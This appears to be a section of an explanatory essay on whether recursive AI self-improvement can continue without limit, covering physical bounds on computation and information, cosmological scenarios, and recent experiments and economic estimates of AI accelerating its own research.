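The human brain has roughly 100 trillion to a quadrillion connections between nerve cells. If each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. This crude estimate could be much too low if the chemistry inside the cells matters for thinking.

The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw roughly a gigawatt, enough for about half a million of the fastest AI chips. At 2 × 10^15 operations a second each, the total is about 10^21. (A chip's operations are calculations with whole numbers or decimals, each worth perhaps a thousand of Lloyd's operations on single bits, but a factor of a thousand hardly matters here.)

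By Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter would compute 10^19 times as fast as the whole data centre, which weighs thousands of tonnes. The ultimate laptop would be about 5 × 10^29 times as fast as the data centre. Hutter and Chalmers therefore had good reason to say that physics rules out infinity but not machines far beyond us, at least in raw computing power.

Steady exponential growth would still close this gap quite soon, because a factor of 5 × 10^29 is only about 99 doublings. If computing power doubled every two years, a machine that started at the data centre's speed would reach the ultimate laptop's speed in about 200 years.

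### What would the extra operations buy?

More operations don't bring proportionally more ability, because the number of operations needed to solve many problems grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a factory has a row of switches, each with two settings, and the only way to find the best combination is to try every one. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, and each additional switch doubles the number. The table gives the longest row for which each machine could try every combination in a year, if each test took one operation.

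| Machine | Operations per second | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain (high estimate) | 10^15 | 74 |
| Gigawatt data centre | 10^21 | 94 |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 157 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10^50 | 193 |

Replacing the data centre with the ultimate laptop multiplies the speed by 5 × 10^29 and adds 99 switches. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies his limits to everything within our cosmic horizon and gets about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, enough for 398 switches. A quantum computer can search with roughly the square root of the number of tries, which would double the figures in the last column, but the number of tries would still grow exponentially. Bremermann made the same point with a grid of 100 × 100 black or white squares, which has more than 10^3,000 patterns. He concluded that faster machines wouldn't solve such problems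 and that researchers would have to look for better methods.

A better method can greatly reduce the computation a problem requires. Suppose a driver wants the fastest route across a city of 100 by 100 blocks, always heading north or east. There are about 9 × 10^58 possible routes, too many for the ultimate laptop to check in a year. But a program can work out the fastest way to each crossing from the fastest ways to the two crossings before it. There are only 10,201 crossings, so an ordinary phone can find the fastest route at once.

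Chess is similar. It has something like 10^120 possible games but fewer than 10^45 legal positions, and a program that works backwards from finished positions has to visit each position rather than play out every game. This is why Hutter could think the universe might have enough matter for a perfect chess player.

For many important problems, nobody has found a fast method that always works, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. People often settle for a good answer instead of the best one. The number of operations a machine can perform is a poor guide to its ability. With 10^29 times the computing power, it might be only slightly better at a given task, and a new method might improve it far more on the same hardware. The number of operations is finite in both cases.

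### How much information fits in a region?

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on information in *Universal upper bound on the entropy-to-energy ratio for bounded systems*, published in 1981. Entropy is, roughly, the amount of information needed to describe the exact state of something. For a system of radius R and total energy E, he argued that

S ≤ 2πER/ħc,

where S is the entropy. Dividing the right-hand side by ln 2 gives the limit in bits.

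*The limits of information* (Freiberger, 2014) explains the thought experiment behind the formula. Suppose someone gently lowers a package into a black hole. The outside world loses the package's entropy, but total entropy can't fall, so the black hole's entropy must rise by at least as much. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its boundary, and physicists can calculate the smallest increase in area that a package of given mass and radius must cause. If the package held more information than the formula allows, lowering it in could make total entropy fall.

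In *The Limits of Information*, Bekenstein estimates that foreseeable technology working with single atoms could store about 10^20 bits in a cube one centimetre wide. His upper bound for the cube is about 10^38 bits, 18 orders of magnitude higher. The encyclopaedia entry *Bekenstein bound* gives a limit of 2.6 × 10^42 bits for an object with the mass and size of a human brain. A 100-gram laptop drive from 2015 stores 8 × 10^12 bits, and *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) puts its limit at around 10^41 bits.

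Adding energy to the region raises Bekenstein's limit, but eventually the contents collapse into a black hole. This leads to a second bound, the holographic bound, which depends only on the region's surface area. Scientific American's *Information in the Holographic Universe* illustrates it with a growing heap of memory chips. The heap's capacity grows with its volume, which increases faster than its surface area, but the heap collapses under its own weight before it can exceed the bound. For a device one centimetre wide, the holographic bound is about 10^66 bits.

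### How certain is the bound?

Physicists have argued for decades about what Bekenstein's bound covers. Don Page imagined a very long coaxial cable, coiled up to fit inside a small sphere. The longer the cable, the less energy a light wave needs to travel along it, so the wave seems to carry information with almost no energy. Bekenstein (2008) replied in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that the cable's energy counts too. The wave couldn't exist without the cable's inner conductor, whose mass alone supplies more than enough energy to satisfy the bound.

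Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, shows that the formula fails for some definitions of energy, size and entropy. In one version, he found violations only when the formula would allow less than about 0.00017 bits. He also presents a provable formulation by Horacio Casini. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, accept Casini's proof but call a general limit on information "folklore rather than established fact". They describe an unusual quantum resource, the zero-bit, which escapes the bound if only the receiver has to stay within a limited region. The bound holds if the sender's space and energy are also limited.

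A machine confined to a region has to both write and read its memory there, so this exception doesn't seem to help it. The argument that follows works with any finite limit for a region of finite size and energy, not just Bekenstein's. Bekenstein's formula fails under Page's alternative definitions, but those definitions still give finite limits.

### Why a chain in a finite region must end

A memory of 3 bits can be in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different states. Similarly, a region that can hold I bits has about 2^I states that a measurement could reliably tell apart. Any machine that fits in the region, including its software and everything it has learned, is one of these states, so the region can hold at most 2^I different machines. If every machine in a chain ranks above its builder on a fixed ranking, no machine can appear twice, so the chain must end after at most 2^I machines.

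The counting-number model, in which every machine has a better successor, fails in a finite region because at least one machine there has no better successor. A long enough chain of machines couldn't even be numbered, since the serial numbers would need more bits than the region can hold.

The ranking has to be fixed because a chain could otherwise go round in a circle forever, like the three machines that took tests in chess, theorem proving and engineering. Even a fixed ranking could allow an endless chain, because the states of a quantum system form a continuous range and the ranking could count differences too small for any test to detect reliably. But if nearly identical machines get nearly identical scores, the gains would have to shrink towards zero and the scores would stay below a ceiling.

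The maximum length of the chain has no practical importance. For a region with the mass and size of a brain, the number has about 8 × 10^41 digits. A Planck time, which may be the shortest time with any physical meaning, is about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. If a new machine had appeared every Planck time since the Big Bang, there would have been only about 10^61 generations. The argument matters because it proves that the region has a best machine, or several that tie. Such a machine would be maximal for its size, though it would generally fall short of AIXI. A chain might reach it after a hundred generations, or get stuck long before reaching it.

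### What would keep the chain going?

A series of self-improving machines can keep improving forever only if later machines can grow too large for any fixed region of space. Freiberger writes that a storage device would need unlimited size or mass to hold unlimited information.

*Complexity, action, and black holes* points out that a box of radiation with a fixed amount of energy can store any amount of information if the box is large enough. By Lloyd's formula for such a box, memory grows with the fourth root of the volume, so a box with 16 times the volume has twice the memory. The number of operations per second stays the same, so each bit can change only half as often.

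Collecting more matter helps, but the speed of light limits how fast machines can do it. If they expand in all directions at nearly that speed, and matter is spread evenly through space, the amount they can reach grows with the cube of the time, so doubling the time gives them eight times as much. This growth has no upper bound, but any exponential eventually overtakes it. A chain of improvements that needed twice the resources at every step, with each step taking the same time, would therefore run short even in an infinite universe.

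More time alone is not enough for unlimited intelligence. A machine with finitely many states must eventually return to one it has been in before. If it follows fixed rules and gets nothing new from outside, it then repeats the same sequence of states. Its total number of operations could still grow without limit, but it would compute nothing new.

Whether machines can get more space, matter and time without limit depends on the future of the universe.

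### Endless thought on a finite store of energy

Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asked whether life could continue forever in a universe that never stops expanding. He proposed that life could think ever more slowly at ever lower temperatures. He assumed that the speed of thought is proportional to temperature and that power use is proportional to temperature squared.

Suppose a civilization goes through a series of stages, each at half the temperature of the last and lasting twice as long. Its members think half as fast in each new stage, so every stage contains the same amount of thought. Power use falls to a quarter, so each stage needs half as much energy as the one before. Infinitely many stages would therefore need only twice the energy of the first, and the total amount of thought would have no limit.

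At very low temperatures, the civilization would produce heat faster than it could radiate it away. Dyson proposed that it hibernate, alternating short periods of activity with ever longer periods of cooling. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy that the Sun radiates in eight hours. In an interview for Web of Stories, he said that distant neighbours could also stay in touch by radio forever, since they would have unlimited time to wait as their messages got slower and slower.

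A civilization with a fixed memory would eventually repeat itself even if it thought forever, so endless thought does not guarantee endless improvement. Dyson wanted memory to keep growing too, and suggested storing information in continuously varying quantities, such as the angle between two stars, which could record more digits as the universe expanded.

In 1998, astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The usual explanation is dark energy, which in the simplest theory has a constant density. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that endless life is impossible in such a universe. Distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so the supply of matter and energy is finite. Accelerating space also has a temperature of about 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and a civilization can't cool below it. Once a civilization reaches that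 temperature, each further stage of thought uses as much energy as the last, and its finite supply eventually runs out.

They also criticized Dyson's plan for a universe without acceleration. A digital computer made of a fixed amount of material has a smallest possible step in energy, and at low enough temperatures it can no longer take that step. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his argument still works for analog computers, which use continuous quantities instead of separate digits. The book also reports that the plan fails if the acceleration continues, and that Dyson came to accept this.

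If dark energy stays constant, the finite-states argument seems to apply to everything our descendants could ever reach. Even at the speed of light, they could never reach galaxies now more than about 17 billion light years away. The holographic formula puts the limit for a region of that size at somewhat over 10^122 bits. Many physicists think this limit is real, though they haven't proved it.

Dark energy may not be constant, however. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) warned that the fate of intelligence depends on how dark energy behaves, and that models of it contradict one another. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which had mapped more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which supernova observations were combined with the DESI data.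 Physicists usually require 5 sigma for a discovery.

If dark energy fades, Dyson's idea could work after all. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* finds that life could persist indefinitely in some models where the acceleration weakens over time. But the DESI results describe the past, and they are consistent with futures in which the expansion keeps accelerating, slows down or reverses.

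### Infinite computation in a collapsing universe

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed the opposite of Dyson's plan. In his "omega point" theory, the universe stops expanding and collapses, and life uses the collapse to perform infinitely many operations before the end. *The Beginning and the End* quotes the physicist David Deutsch's summary, in which space and time are finite but memory, computing steps and energy are unlimited.

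A collapsing universe gets hotter as it shrinks, and if it shrinks faster in some directions than in others, the temperature differences can power machines. By Lloyd's formula, more energy allows faster operations. Suppose the speed doubles whenever the time left halves. If a machine performs a trillion operations in the first six months of the universe's last year, it performs another trillion in the next three months, and another in the six weeks after that. There are infinitely many halvings, so the total is infinite. This is the same series as Yudkowsky's halving times, but with a physical source for the speed.

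Tipler's theory needs a universe that collapses, which constant dark energy would prevent. Fading dark energy would make a collapse harder to rule out. In a 2025 model by the physicists Luu, Qiu and Tye, based partly on the DESI data, the universe collapses about 33 billion years after the Big Bang, or roughly 20 billion years from now, though many other models also fit the data.

Infinite computation would require more than a collapsing universe. Light would have to be able to cross the whole universe repeatedly until the end, or the machines would break up into isolated parts. Life would have to spread everywhere and steer the collapse to keep those crossings possible. The machines would also have to survive temperatures that rise without limit and keep working in intervals shorter than a Planck time, where no known theory applies. If a Planck time is the shortest possible step, each part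 of the machine can take only finitely many steps before the end. The total could then be infinite only if the number of parts grew without limit while the space for them shrank to nothing.

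## What does the record of AI improving AI show?

AI systems have improved parts of themselves in experiments, and by late 2026 they were speeding up research at the companies that build them. This record can show how strongly such improvements have led to further ones so far, and which parts of the work people still have to do. No such record can show that intelligence will rise to infinity, because it covers a finite number of machines with finite scores.

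A ceiling could also lie far ahead without showing up in the record. Ord gives the standard equation for growth that levels off, in which capability A improves at a rate of kA − kA²/K and never passes K. If K is a million and capability starts at 1, the percentage growth rate is only 0.1% lower after capability has risen a thousandfold. No current measure of AI could detect a change that small.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

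*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and change programs. In each round, an agent looks at its results on a coding test, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes the test and joins an archive if it can still edit programs. The system picks agents from the archive to modify in later rounds, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Keeping weaker agents helped, since the line that led to the best agent included two that scored below their parents.

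After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications, and its gains tapered off quickly. The difference is some of the best evidence that improved agents can be better at making further improvements, as Chalmers's argument requires. But the language model and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

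*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the crucial step more directly, using AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for AI research tasks. In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the handmade one on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, a subject not covered by the tasks used to select rewrites. However, Weco AI was testing its own system, and two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

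In that experiment the handmade agent proposed every rewrite, so the improved agents weren't building their own successors. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, in which they had one of the improved agents propose the rewrites. Across three runs each, the improved agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the handmade agent's at 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs are too few to establish a difference. So AIDE² got better at research tasks without clearly getting better at improving itself. This is roughly what one would expect to see if the proportionality thesis were false, but the test is too small to show that it is.

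*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by putting the procedure that makes the modifications into the same editable program as the agent. Its system outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine and other earlier systems on tasks including coding, reviewing papers and grading olympiad mathematics solutions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. Many systems that people call self-improving don't meet that standard, because they only use a fixed method to search for better programs.

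Testing is another obstacle, since each new agent has to attempt many tasks before anyone knows whether it is better. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents could choose which changes to keep by inspecting the code instead. That would shorten each round, but it would replace measured results with the agents' judgment.

### Changing the model itself

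Software around a fixed language model can only make better use of what the model already has. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, went some way towards improving the model too. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve sped up a core calculation in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on, by 23% on average. This cut total training time by 1%.

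The two figures imply that the calculation took up about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback took months, because a better training program helps AlphaEvolve only once a new model is ready.

In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors reported that an AI model had directly edited some of its own 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model had access to graded answers to practice mathematics problems and could test itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing an edit. In the main series of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another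 raised it by 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

Each session started from the original weights, so the gains never built on one another. The experiment therefore shows only one step of improvement. Nobody had independently repeated it by late November.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Reported gain |
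|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Language model, tests, rules for choosing agents | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| AlphaEvolve | Any program with an automatic score | Language models during a run, choice of problem | 1% off Gemini's training time |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Language models, tests, rule for accepting rewrites | Grade of 0.703 to 0.778 |
| Fan and Liu's model | Some of its own weights | Starting weights in each session, tests | 57.2% to 63.8% in mathematics |

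*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, in limited settings. It finds no study that establishes unrestricted self-improvement or self-improvement that reliably speeds up.

### How much faster is research at the companies?

AI companies have a more complete loop than any of these experiments, because their staff use current models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote the code for its models themselves until 2023. They then began copying short passages from chatbots, and since 2025 they have used agents that write and edit whole files.

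Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of their job, so they didn't necessarily do eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. If output depends equally on code and on everything else, in the formula economists usually use, then eight times the code with everything else unchanged gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

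Asking researchers how much AI helps them isn't a reliable alternative. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its wording and people's poor record at judging such effects. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much research could speed up before AI did all of it.

METR later spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's progress, using interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. It estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR was confident that a faster increase in training computation didn't explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was uncertain.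 If the share is right, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before.

That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, since a constant speed-up wouldn't change the shape of the curve of progress over time. METR found no conclusive evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress in the coming year. It also found that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the essential stages of training.

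OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but their success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that they succeed without help on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

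People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said their own idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Several complained that AI agents lacked taste in research, though one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

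OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI than before. By October, each was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This measures how much AI they use, not what their research produces. The success rates rose much less over a similar period, which fits Naam's argument that AI's advantage in real research is smaller than it appears in the best-known charts.

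### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They consider what happens if AI software becomes 1% more efficient. The systems trained with it become somewhat more capable, which makes research more productive and leads to further gains in efficiency. Progress accelerates if those further gains exceed the original 1%.

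They write the condition as

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1,

where r is the research returns and each response is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. To estimate the result, they measure capability on Epoch's Capabilities Index. They find that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From what engineers report about the help they get, they estimate that it has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop then has about 60% of the strength it needs, although it seems to be getting stronger.

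The estimate is rough. When an earlier version of the work came out in July 2026, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also uses engineers' reports of their own productivity, a kind of evidence METR had criticized in Anthropic's survey.

As with other cases of diminishing returns, capability can still grow without limit when the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. If the growth exponent p is 0.5, for example, each doubling of capability takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, but the doublings never stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this "fizzling out", which accurately describes the growth rate but misleadingly suggests that capability stops rising. Their estimate is evidence against a finite-time singularity under present conditions,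 but it doesn't show whether capability has a ceiling.

They also consider that the acceleration might stay narrow. To sustain the feedback loop, AI has to be good at improving algorithms, which may require quite different abilities from running a hospital or settling a dispute. Algorithms are relatively easy to test, so AI might quickly make its own software more efficient while its other abilities grew at the old pace.

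### How do researchers estimate the returns?

The returns to research, r, are the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues collect published figures that allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a third of research spending goes to people, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to computing, which grows 3.3-fold. If we weight the two growth rates by their shares of spending, research effort triples every year. One study estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining falls to a third each year, so efficiency also triples. In that case r is 1, which is on the border.

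Other estimates of efficiency growth run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. The figures for effort are also uncertain, because outsiders mostly count all of a company's employees rather than just its researchers, and have no data on how much computing the companies use to run AI for research.

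Estimates from other kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found returns of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. For Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. They assumed the number would fall as software approached its limits, so even a high value today wouldn't imply growth to infinity.

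### Would scarce computing stop the loop?

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. In 2024, by one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for the final training of the models it released, and most of the rest for experiments and other training runs. If AI supplied millions of researchers but no additional chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

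This objection can raise the threshold for r considerably. With computing fixed, doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the number of AI researchers. If researchers account for a third of research effort and experiments for two thirds, as in the calculation above, this raises total effort by only 26%. For progress to accelerate, r would then have to be above 3 instead of 1, and most of the estimates are below 3.

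The problem is worse if researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all, just as adding cooks produces no more bread once the ovens are full. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far AI companies can substitute between researchers and experiments, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments, both parts of research effort double and the threshold for r goes back to 1. This holds for experiments of a fixed size, but not for ideas that researchers can only test on the largest models, if those models keep growing to fill the available computing.

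Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 paper on the software explosion, add that better researchers can get more out of their experiments by choosing more informative ones, catching mistakes before a run begins and stopping a run once the outcome is clear. This seems plausible for some of the work, since people surely waste a good part of the computing they use. But these savings have a limit, because they can at most eliminate the waste.

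The supply of chips can also grow. Better AI earns more money, which AI companies already spend on more computing for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add enough feedback to sustain an acceleration when the software loop alone is too weak. The economic loop is slower, though, because it depends on building factories and power stations.

None of these arguments implies a limit on intelligence. Researchers with a fixed supply of computing could keep making discoveries as long as there was something left to discover, even if they had to wait for every result. The shortage limits how quickly one improvement can lead to the next.

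### How far could software improve?

Some improvements clearly have a limit. For example, if software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of the work than with others, which could produce a burst of growth that ends on its own.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a million times as efficient reduces the total to just over 50. However efficient the second process becomes, training as a whole never becomes more than twice as efficient.

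*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. Many observers say AI agents contribute to research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. A robot with a fixed reach would quickly strip the low branches, and the harvest would then return to the pace of people on ladders. The agents' reach has been growing, so the record so far doesn't show where the speedup in research would end.

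For software as a whole, Davidson and Houlden guessed that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion (20 to 53 doublings) after AI reached the level of human researchers. They based this partly on how little the human brain needs in order to learn. In their forecast, even a successful software explosion is therefore bounded for any given stock of computers. They thought such an explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into less than one, but put the chance of it fitting in more than ten years at only about 20%.

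### Do harder ideas rule out an explosion?

Thorstad's case against the intelligence explosion relies partly on evidence that good ideas become harder to find. The best-known example comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The semiconductor industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

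The example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which is about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. If machines could turn each doubling of transistors into a doubling of research effort, that ratio would be far higher than an explosion needs.

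Bloom and colleagues found much lower returns in other fields, and about 0.3 for the American economy. With returns of 0.3, machines that only increased the number of researchers would not produce accelerating growth. Thorstad is therefore right that ideas get harder to find, but whether this prevents an explosion depends on how much harder they get and how quickly the number of researchers grows, and nobody knows the answer for AI to within a factor of two.

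Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks would slow the process, since a rapid gain in one part of a system does little good when another part lags behind. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is a small example, and OpenAI's agents, which are much better at monitoring experiments than at writing difficult code, may be a larger one. Total progress is bounded if machines can never improve the slowest part, as in the example of the two training processes, but if they can improve it slowly, the bottleneck only delays progress. His two arguments therefore count mainly against rapid growth. They make growth to infinity by a fixed date much less likely, but they don't show that a slower chain of improvements must stop.

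### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet objected to the idea of a mind that improves itself in isolation. He argued that a person's intelligence depends on a body, a language, an education and a civilization full of books and tools as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would soon achieve little. He said that most people of exceptional IQ never solve an exceptional problem. He also argued that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet its progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

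Yudkowsky replied the same year that people have much the same surroundings as chimpanzees once did, and that the difference between their brains explains why only people reached the Moon. Human brains produced civilization. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which within days surpassed everything people had learned about Go over centuries. In his view, how fast human institutions improve is a poor guide to how fast a machine that can change its own design would improve.

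Yudkowsky's reply is convincing on whether better brains matter, but less so on how far they could go without new experience, because a computer can generate all the experience that Go requires. The weather result for AIDE² gives him some support, since its agents did well on a kind of problem that wasn't in the selection tasks, although that problem also had an automatic score.

Chollet's position allows more growth than his title suggests. He denies that growth would be explosive, but steady linear progress, like counting, has no upper limit.

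Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, makes a similar argument about automated research. Reed disputes the common expectation that AI will become superhuman in every field soon after it takes over its own development. Reed thinks that becoming good at solving a kind of problem requires a supply of such problems, which can only come from slow and expensive contact with the world. An AI that never left the data centre might become extremely good at AI research but remain mediocre at governing a city. The argument is about the time and expense of reaching superhuman ability in every field, and it allows machines to keep improving through wider use.

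### Can a machine think its way past a shortage of data?

Sebastian Benthall argued in 2017, in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, that a machine can't improve its predictions very far just by changing its own program. A better program helps only until it has used all the information in the data. For example, if a machine estimates how often a biased coin lands heads from 100 tosses, its typical error will be about five percentage points, and no amount of intelligence can reduce that much without more data. Cutting the error to half a point takes about 10,000 tosses.

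This limit is real, but it applies only to a fixed set of data about a particular question. A machine that can toss the coin again can keep reducing its error. Benthall concluded that people should worry less about machines that rewrite themselves and more about who controls data and storage, which suggests he saw access to more data as the way past the limit.

The argument is weaker for questions that can be answered by thinking, such as which move is best in Go or how to make a program faster. Much of AI research involves such questions, though testing a new training method usually takes an experiment. These experiments also produce new data, so a shortage of existing text wouldn't by itself stop a chain of machines that could run them. The chain would then depend on the supply of computing and, for many practical skills, on how quickly results can be obtained from the outside world.
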